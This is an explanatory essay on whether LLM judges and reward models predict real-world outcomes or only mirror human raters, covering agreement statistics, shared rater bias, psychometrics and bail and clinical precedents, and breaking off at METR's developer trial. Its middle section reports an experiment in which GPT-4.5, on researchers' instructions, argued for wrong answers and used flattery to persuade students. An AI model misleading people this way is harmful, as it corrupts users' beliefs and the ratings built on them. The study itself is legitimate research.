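# Can Model Judges Predict Real Outcomes Rather Than Human Opinions?

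## What does a model judge measure, and what counts as an outcome?

A model judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or autorater, is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Companies and academics use model judges, mainly because of cost, to rank chatbots, to decide whether a new version of a product beats the old one, and to provide a training signal for further models. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts took over an hour on average for each comparison, and an automated grader was faster and cheaper. The practice has spread quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 health studies that used a model judge: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

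Researchers normally accept a model judge once its verdicts match those of human raters. A human rating here is a score or preference that someone gives an output without seeing its consequences, such as a programmer's opinion that code looks right or a teacher's opinion that an explanation is clear. A downstream outcome is what happens when somebody uses the output, measured independently of anyone's opinion of it, such as whether the program crashes or the pupil passes a test. If human ratings are a poor guide to outcomes, a judge can match the ratings closely and still predict outcomes poorly.

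### How a judge produces a score

Most model judges are general-purpose models given a prompt that contains the original task, the output to grade, the grading criteria (the rubric) and a format for the verdict. The model replies as it would to any other prompt, often with some reasoning before the verdict, and a program extracts the score. Of the 134 health studies, 132 used this kind of prompt, and only ten gave the judge extra training for its task.

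*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had already written without seeing the answers, it accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20.

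A recent benchmark from Google DeepMind shows the whole path from output to score. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, gave AI agents 200 professional tasks that depend on reading files such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. In a sample task published separately from the 200, the agent has to work out from maps and elevation data which council buildings in a city suit solar panels. Professionals in each field wrote the rubrics, with about 71 criteria per task, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, runs code to inspect things like spreadsheet formulas, and returns a pass or a fail on every criterion. The score is the weighted share of passes:

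$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An output that passes criteria of weight 5 and 2 and fails one of weight 3 scores 7 out of 10. The judge never receives the maps or other input files, because each criterion states the expected value. People therefore made most of the decisions about what makes the work good before the judge ran, and recorded them in the rubric.

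A reward model is a judge of a different build. Developers train it on human preferences and then use its score to train another model. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the standard recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number $r$ for each answer, and assume that the probability of a person preferring the chosen answer $c$ to the rejected answer $r'$ depends on the gap between their numbers:

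$$P(c \succ r') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_{r'})}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Training adjusts the network to minimize the penalty $-\log P$ across all the pairs. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, $P$ is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point below, $P$ is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies the same formula to AI tutors, using small base models with half a billion to two billion parameters.

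The calculation uses a record of which answer people preferred and doesn't include what happened to anyone who acted on the answer. The textbook also describes an "outcome reward model", but "outcome" has a narrower meaning there, because the model predicts whether a solution ends in the correct final answer.

### Validation by agreement with people

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how model judges are usually tested. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item in a trial set and merge them into one "gold label". They then run the judge on the same items and report how often its ratings match the gold labels.

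The best-known figure for how often a model judge agrees with people comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues published. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time. Two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, and random choice would have given 50%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge is a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which is a fair reading of their data. But they also call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility", a larger assumption that their study does not test.

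Three years later the procedure has changed little. In the Google DeepMind study, three experts independently graded one output for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of criterion verdicts, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. I would expect agreement this high from rubrics full of factual checks. The judge's errors leaned towards leniency. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, but failed only 2.1% of those they passed. Singh and colleagues did not check how any of the outputs performed in actual use.

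*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the usual inference that when judges agree with humans about as well as humans agree with each other, this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". In education, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* for a judge that scores how well people collaborate in a group chat. They use human ratings both to check the judge and to help build it, by fitting a regression to the ratings that turns the model's verdicts on single messages into a score for the whole conversation.

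Checking a judge's agreement with human raters is a sensible way to test whether it can replace them, but the test is weaker when the raters are unsure. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many rating tasks have more than one defensible answer, and that forcing raters to choose "yes" or "no" hides this. In their experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such ambiguity. If the raters share a mistaken belief, a judge can also increase its agreement with them by repeating the mistake.

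### Chance agreement and rank correlation

Percentage agreement also misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a company tries 100 changes to a product, of which 80 bring no gain and 20 help. One judge answers "no gain" every time and is right 80% of the time, even though it never identifies a change that helps. Another tries to tell the changes apart and makes mistakes in both directions.

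| | Always answers "no gain" | Tells changes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 changes with no gain | 80 | 65 |
| Correct on the 20 changes that help | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy expected by chance | 80% | 62% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 |

Both judges are right 80 times in 100, yet the constant one would never find a change worth releasing. Cohen's kappa exposes the difference. It measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

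$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own proportions of "gain" and "no gain" but assigned them at random. The discriminating judge outputs "gain" 30 times and "no gain" 70 times, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

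In the Google DeepMind study, raw agreement was 96.2% and chance agreement was 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91. Li and colleagues cite a health study whose judge reached 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, which implies chance agreement of about 51%.

Many judges give graded scores, and researchers then check whether the judge puts items in the right order. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. If two rankings of five answers differ only by swapping the top two, nine of the ten pairs match, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while rho is 0.9. Because the two statistics use different scales, a tau of 0.4 may reflect as strong a relation as a noticeably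 higher rho.

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scores every essay two points too high can have a rho of 1 and never give the same mark as the teacher. Rank correlation also needs some spread in the scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge and 16 human experts gave almost everything top marks, which left little to rank, although the judge was within a point of the human average in most cases. The experts' rankings barely agreed, with an average rho of 0.158 between pairs of experts. The judge agreed more closely with the experts' average, but that comparison favors the judge, because averaging 16 people's scores cancels much of the noise in any one expert's scores.

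An overall correlation can also hide disagreement about which cases are hard to rate. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries and found a rho of 0.37 with human estimates of quality. They also measured how difficult individual ratings were, based on how far raters strayed from the scores a statistical model predicted. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models were almost uncorrelated (rho 0.09). With only expert raters and the larger models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

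All these statistics work equally well with an outcome in place of the human rating. A kappa of 0.6 is calculated the same way whether the judge is compared with doctors' opinions or patients' recovery, but it measures very different things in the two cases.

### Reliability, construct validity and criterion validity

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, has names for those questions. Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it grades the same material again or sees two answers in the opposite order. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped only 65% of the time on pairs of very similar answers. Construct validity is how well a score measures the attribute it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or clarity. Criterion validity is how strongly a score is associated with an external outcome it is meant to stand for.

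A judge can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits altered only the wording, while others changed the right answer, for example by stretching a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting a hedge. When the judges were set to keep their verdicts on about 94% of the wording-only edits, they changed them on only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict. The study also found that a simple rule using only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, which casts doubt on what a judge's agreement with humans proves.

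Construct validity does not establish criterion validity either. Even if a judge measures the clarity of explanations perfectly, studying the judge alone cannot show whether clear explanations make pupils learn more. Conversely, a crude feature such as the length of a conversation may predict a purchase without measuring any kind of quality.

Reliability limits criterion validity. If the errors in two measures are random and independent, the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if a judge has a reliability of 0.5 and the outcome is measured with a reliability of 0.8, their correlation can be at most 0.63.

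Researchers use these terms differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows a scheme in which predictive validity, which is close to criterion validity, is part of construct validity. Separating criterion validity from construct validity makes a gap in the research easier to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, observe that researchers have validated every main way of evaluating dialogue, from word-overlap formulas to crowd voting, against human judgement. "Quality" has come to mean agreement with human preferences, and researchers have mostly not tested whether those preferences predict results.

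### From output to outcome

Between an AI system's output and its lasting effect lie several things that one could measure.

| | Coding | Tutoring | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A patch for a software bug | An explanation of a pupil's mistake | A reply about a persistent cough |
| Judge score | Marks for correctness and style | A reward model's score | Passes and fails on accuracy and safety |
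| Human rating | A reviewer's opinion of the patch | A teacher's opinion of the explanation | A doctor's opinion of the reply |
| User behaviour | The developer merges the patch or rewrites it | The pupil tries another problem or gives up | The person books an appointment or waits |
| Lasting outcome | The bug stays fixed, and the work took less time | A better result on a test weeks later | Timely treatment and better health |

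The judge score and the human rating are both assessments of the output itself, which explains why they can agree so well. What people do with the output is already a downstream outcome, because someone can observe it without asking for an opinion. This behaviour often serves as a surrogate, an easier or earlier measure used in place of an outcome that is slow or hard to observe. A good output may still not lead to the intended behaviour, as when a patient misreads a reply that any doctor would approve. Even when it does, the final outcome may be bad, as when a developer merges a plausible patch that breaks something else.

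Ratings are still useful because they arrive quickly and concern only the output. A pupil's test result also depends on sleep, the teacher and last year's lessons, so even a faultless judge's scores for explanations would correlate only modestly with individual pupils' results. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a bad judge or a noisy outcome, and telling these apart takes large samples or controlled experiments.

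In some fields, a rating is nearly the same as the outcome. If a joke is meant to amuse, a listener's report of being amused is about as close to the outcome as anyone can get. The two can still differ, because a paid rater judging the two-hundredth joke of the day may not react as the audience would, and a viewer can enjoy a series every night and later regret the lost sleep.

Whether a satisfaction score counts as an outcome or a rating depends on the setting. Satisfying callers is much of what the operator of a complaints desk is trying to achieve, so a score collected after the call is a reasonable outcome. A pupil's satisfaction with a tutor is an opinion of the lesson, and the pupil may be most pleased with a tutor who simply gave away the answer.

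A completed sale can be checked in the payment records without relying on anyone's opinion. It is an outcome for the seller, but for the buyer it is a behaviour whose value only becomes clear later. On the matchmaking platform that Chen, Liu and colleagues studied, a sale meant that a parent had paid for the service, hoping to find a partner for a son or daughter. A judge could predict payments well by favouring conversations that pressed people into buying. Testing whether it also predicted any benefit to the buyers would require other data, such as refunds, renewals or how many of the children had met anyone.

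## Does a judge that copies human raters inherit their errors?

A judge that reproduces human ratings can avoid individual raters' errors, but it inherits the errors that most raters share. One teacher marks harshly after a bad night and another dislikes semicolons, and these quirks cancel out across many teachers. But if most teachers wrongly believe that longer explanations teach more, averaging their marks preserves that error, and a judge trained on the marks will also reward length. Such a belief is a shared prior, a bias common to raters and judges that makes them agree with each other whether or not it is true.

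### Signal, shared bias and noise

Suppose that rater $i$ gives an output the score

$$R_i = S + B + E_i$$

Here $S$ is the signal, the part of the score that follows the outcome. $B$ is a bias common to all raters, such as a taste for length, and $E_i$ is noise peculiar to rater $i$. The three parts vary independently from one output to the next. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the signal equal the outcome, and let signal, bias and noise have variances of 1, 1 and 2. A single rating then has a variance of 4, and its correlation with the outcome is

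$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 4}} = 0.50$$

A perfect model of the raters predicts $S + B$, because the noise can't be predicted from the output. That prediction has a variance of 2, so it correlates $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ with the outcome, compared with 0.50 for a single rater. Averaging more ratings also reduces the noise, but gradually. The average of $n$ ratings correlates $1/\sqrt{2 + 2/n}$ with the outcome, which is 0.58 for two raters, 0.67 for ten and 0.70 for a hundred. The correlation never exceeds 0.71, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias.

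The decomposition suggests that, given enough training data, a judge fine-tuned on human evaluations inherits the raters' biases but not their inconsistencies, which cancel out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) goes further, claiming that such a judge inevitably inherits both.

Agreement statistics do not penalize the bias either. With the same variances, three imaginary judges and a second human rater would score as follows.

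| Scorer | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the average of very many raters | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Judge that copies the raters ($S + B$) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Judge that measures only the signal ($S$) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Judge that measures only the shared bias ($B$) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The judge that predicts the outcome perfectly and the judge that predicts nothing both agree with a rater exactly as well as a second human does, so both would pass the usual test. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will pick the one that copies the raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a new test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators, acknowledges that every test that uses human annotations as its reference has this limitation.

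Nobody can work out the size of the bias from the ratings either, because different mixes of signal and bias can produce ratings that look the same. In the example, two raters correlate 0.50 because signal and bias together make up half of the variance. They would still correlate 0.50 if the signal had a variance of 2 and there were no bias, in which case the copy would predict the outcome perfectly. The correlation would also be 0.50 if the bias had a variance of 2 and there were no signal, but then the copy would be useless.

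If the signal itself correlates only 0.5 with the outcome, because many other things affect real results, the single rater's correlation with the outcome drops to 0.25 and the copy's to 0.35. The ratio between them stays the same.

### Why agreement does not carry over to outcomes

A judge's scores can correlate with raters' scores, and the raters' scores with the outcome, without the judge's scores correlating with the outcome.

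Take a judge's score $J$, a rating $R$ and an outcome $Y$, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the judge and rating correlate at $a = 0.8$, and the rating and outcome at $b = 0.3$. Split the judge's score and the outcome into a part that the rating predicts and a remainder:

$$J = aR + e, \qquad Y = bR + u$$

The remainder $e$ is the judge's departure from the rating, with variance $1 - a^2$. The remainder $u$ is everything about the outcome that the rating misses, with variance $1 - b^2$. Neither remainder correlates with $R$, so multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

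$$\mathrm{corr}(J, Y) = ab + \mathrm{cov}(e, u)$$

The two known correlations fix the first term and leave the second free. The only constraint on it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size. Therefore

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; \mathrm{corr}(J,Y) \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With the numbers above, $ab$ is 0.24 and the square root is $0.6 \times 0.954 = 0.57$, so the judge's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* derives the bounds this way, and *When is correlation transitive* derives them geometrically. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to angles of 36.9° and 72.5°. The angle between judge and outcome must lie between their difference, 35.7°, and their sum, 109.4°, which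 have cosines of 0.81 and −0.33.

The judge's correlation with the outcome could even be negative unless the two known correlations, judge with raters and raters with outcome, are large enough. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that their squares must add up to more than 1 to guarantee a positive correlation. Here the correlations are 0.8 and 0.3, so their squares add up to only 0.73. With a judge that agrees with raters at 0.8, the ratings would have to correlate above 0.6 with the outcome to rule out a negative correlation. A judge that agrees at 0.95 narrows the range, but if the ratings correlate 0.3 with the outcome, the judge's own correlation with it could still be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.58.

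The extremes are unlikely. The correlation would fall to −0.33 only if the judge's departures from the raters ran exactly opposite to everything the raters miss. If the departures had nothing to do with the outcome, the correlation would be 0.24. The bounds are mainly useful for showing that we still need to know whether the judge tends to be right when it departs from the raters.

### Statistical models of human experts

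Psychologists were testing copies of human judgement decades before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each psychologist saw only a patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient from least to most psychotic. Goldberg imitated each psychologist by fitting a linear regression to their ratings, with one weight per scale and without using the diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists and their imitations with the diagnoses.

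| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average | 0.33 |
| Average of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Actuarial formula (three scales added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |

The models outperformed the psychologists they imitated in 86% of cases, and still did so in 72% when Goldberg fitted them on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. The gains were small, though, and a crude formula did far better than any model of a typical or average psychologist.

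An equation from the research on clinical judgement, known as the lens model, explains both results. It breaks down a judge's accuracy $r_a$:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis from the 11 scales. $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings, so it falls when the psychologist is inconsistent. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the psychologist weights the scales correctly. $C$ captures any correct insight that a linear formula cannot express. For the typical psychologist, Goldberg's figures are $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The first term is therefore 0.24 and the second is 0.05.

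A model of the psychologist applies its formula with perfect consistency and includes no insight beyond it, so its accuracy is $G R_e$, or 0.31. Compared with the psychologist, it gains 0.07 from consistency and loses 0.05 from the missing insight. Copying leaves $G$ unchanged, so the model keeps the psychologist's wrong weights and falls short of the 0.46 that the best linear formula reaches.

Averaging all 29 psychologists raised $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72. If their errors in weighting the scales had been independent, averaging so many judges should have brought the weights much closer to the correct ones. Most of the error must therefore have been shared, like the bias $B$ above. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", a simulation of them will also weight it badly.

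Goldberg's criterion was a diagnosis made by other professionals, so the study compares opinion based on a questionnaire with fuller professional opinion, not with what later happened to the patients. It also cannot show how much a model gains from the clinician's knowledge and how much from consistency. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that linear models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, even when their weights come from simulating a clinician or are all equal. Some of the benefit of copying an expert evidently has little to do with that expert's knowledge.

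Bail decisions allow a cleaner comparison with an actual outcome. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analysed 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Bail judges there have to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model on defendants' behaviour and another on the bail judges' decisions, and gave both the same kind of information, such as the current charge and criminal record.

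The models are hard to test because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of bail judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and asked which of them a stricter policy should jail. The next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and reduced missed court appearances by 9.9%. Using the model of the bail judges to jail the same number would have reduced them by 13.4%. The model did better than the people it imitated, as Goldberg's models had, and so did models trained on a single bail judge's cases.

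Yet jailing people in the order the copy recommended achieved only about half the improvement of the model of defendants' behaviour. The two models differed in what they learned to predict, so the remaining gap suggests that bail judges make consistent errors. The judges may have had aims other than court attendance, but a release rule based on the risk of missing court also cut rearrests, including those for violent crimes. Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

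Training on judgements thus produced a modest gain in both fields, but a formula or model based on the target did much better. Reward models closely resemble the copies, because developers fit them to human preferences. A general-purpose model that receives a rubric and was never exposed to the raters' verdicts resembles the copies less.

### Length, formatting and severity

If human votes on chatbot answers contain a shared bias, it may be a preference for certain surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a rule based on such features reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes across 2,575 pairs of answers. The rule used only features like length, punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. GPT-4's 85% agreement comes from a different selection of votes, but the comparison suggests that a judge could achieve perhaps half of GPT-4's advantage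 over the 50% expected by chance without understanding either answer.

The voters may still have been right, since longer answers may have contained more useful material. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the votes reflect a preference for length itself.

Attempts to remove a length cue from a test set can backfire. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, constrained the preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model that simply favored short answers would beat chance. RM-Bench pairs each answer with alternatives at three levels of stylistic polish, and a predictor based on surface features was only 54.7% accurate there.

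*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. When both kinds of judge fall for an invented citation, their verdicts become less accurate even though they agree more.

Model judges can also rely on a cue more than people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model judges' ratings of how verbose various models were. The model judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Verbosity should depend partly on length, but a long answer to a complicated question need not be verbose, and the human raters seem to have allowed for that more than the model judges did.

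A model's marks can correlate with human marks and still be much too harsh or too lenient by comparison. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3).

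Trained human markers differ much less in severity than models do. On a set of English essays, two human markers differed on average by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

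So the models did not inherit this error from their raters. The error matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. It also matters when a developer changes models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so switching to it would look like a sharp decline in the pupils' writing on a school's dashboard.

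Marking each essay several times made a model's scores more stable, but Sunkavalli observes that this only makes a biased score more precise. Averaging also leaves bias in human raters' scores, but here the remaining bias is the model's.

Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. When the models marked the same English essays as trained human markers, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human marker. His first comparison had suggested that the effect might be stronger in models, but it used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the people. He regards the question of whether models are more affected as open. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the models tested.

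### Raters who never learn what was right

Biases like these could fade if human raters learned how the answers they liked turned out, but they normally don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to people's trust in an assistant when that information is missing.

Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and did no better than chance. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation measured how much the students still relied on it.

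In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, the students received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of them when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong.

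Students had felt unsure about those final questions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment in which the assistant tried to talk students out of the correct answer they had been most confident about. They assigned feedback at random. The table shows the share of students who gave up that answer after a conversation.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
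|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is too small to distinguish from chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the assistant's influence.

The students could detect some errors. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about these questions, so they may have known enough to resist wrong advice. Even without feedback, students in the second experiment guessed that the unhelpful assistant had made more mistakes than the helpful one, but they still followed its advice.

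The experiments measured reliance on the assistant, and nobody graded its answers as a paid rater would. The participants were undergraduates at one institution, talking to one model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Still, a rater who compares two answers and moves on to the next pair gets no feedback, like some of the students. If a fluent wrong argument convinces raters about as often as a sound one, raters will reward fluency, and so will a model trained on their ratings. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these conversations, and it may similarly bias ratings of personal advice.

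Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) also found, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, that people were worse than statistical algorithms at predicting reoffending in three of the four datasets tested. The gap was particularly wide when people did not learn immediately whether each prediction was correct.

### What a prompted judge adds of its own

The argument that judges inherit the errors of the raters they copy applies most directly to models that learned from ratings alone. A prompted judge has been trained on textbooks, program code and medical guidelines that a given rater may never have read, and it can work out its own answer before grading someone else's. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were right about half the time, whereas the model that misled them could have answered the questions correctly if asked to. It would probably have judged answers to those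 questions better than the students did, and close agreement with their ratings would have been a sign that it was judging badly.

Under this decomposition, a judge can agree less with a rater than a perfect copy does and still predict the outcome better. Suppose a judge carries only half of the raters' shared bias and adds a small independent error with a variance of 0.25. Its correlation with one rater falls to 0.61, from 0.71 for the perfect copy, while its correlation with the outcome rises from 0.71 to 0.82. Another judge might keep all of the shared bias and add a larger independent error, with a variance of 0.67. Its correlation is 0.61 with both the rater and the outcome. A reader therefore can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether a judge predicts the outcome better or worse than the perfect copy.

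Model judges sometimes depart from human raters for the worse. Essay judges, for example, differ in severity. Another example comes from scientific claims that Chen and colleagues edited. When an edit deleted a hedge, human annotators usually recognised that the new sentence claimed more, but the seven judges changed their verdict on only 21% of the edits the annotators had confirmed. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit extended a claim to a new field. The annotators saw both versions side by side, which probably made their task easier, but a judge that overlooks unwarranted confidence will reward it.

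*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 210 short science answers, built so that the correct marks were known in advance, and found a bias towards leniency. Each answer contained a random selection from ten required points. A missing point was often replaced with a sentence of similar length on the same topic that did not make the point. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and refused credit for 0.1% of those present. A judge with this bias would favour answers that sound relevant, as a hurried human marker might.

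### Evidence that would separate better judges from worse ones

Cases where the judge and the raters disagree show which of them chooses better. Suppose a judge sides with the majority of raters on 850 out of 1,000 pairs of answers. On those pairs both choose the same answer, so the results can't separate them. The other 150 pairs can, provided that people use both answers and somebody measures the results. If the judge's choice leads to the better outcome in 90 of the 150, its disagreements with the raters are useful on the whole, but if it does so in only 60, the raters chose better.

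The earlier equation gives a similar test for graded scores. The analyst multiplies the judge's correlation with the raters by the raters' correlation with the outcome, then compares the product with the judge's actual correlation with the outcome. If the actual correlation is higher, the judge's departures from the raters carry information about the outcome; if it is lower, they mislead. The ratings must be averages over many people, or the analyst must correct for their noise. With a single noisy rater, even the perfect copy in the first example appears to add information, because it correlates 0.71 with the outcome while the product is only 0.35. With the average of very many raters, both figures are 0.71, so the copy no longer appears to add anything.

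When outcomes take a long time to observe, constructed cases can test for particular biases. Zhu's missing points are one example. Another test pairs a correct answer in short, plain prose with a wrong answer in polished paragraphs with invented references, then swaps the styles. If the raters and the judge both choose by style, they share a bias. If only the raters do, the judge is right to disagree with them. These tests can reveal errors in judging correctness, but they don't show whether a correct answer helps the person who receives it.

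Researchers could also ask the same people to rate outputs before and after they learn the consequences. A judge that matches the later ratings better than the earlier ones has probably avoided some of the raters' initial mistakes. A closer match to the earlier ratings would suggest that it shares those mistakes. This would need a new study, since the ratings normally used to validate judges are collected only before raters learn the consequences.

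Adding more judges is a poor substitute for any of these tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, and that their errors become more alike as they improve. Ten such judges may therefore supply little more evidence than one, which also matters for models that rate classroom teaching or predict product experiments. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking dataset labels, treats agreement as a possible sign of either a correct label or a bias the annotators share, and updates its estimates of both together as new judgements arrive. *Decision Models* also cites evidence that panels of smaller judges from different vendors can reduce bias, but averaging their judgements can only remove the bias they don't share.

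## Do ratings of AI help match results in coding and computer work?

Programmers can be wrong about whether an AI tool saves them time. Several experiments have recorded both what people believed about AI help and what happened when they used it. In all but one, the opinions came from humans, so the experiments mainly show how well a model judge would predict results if it agreed with programmers or other users.

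### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

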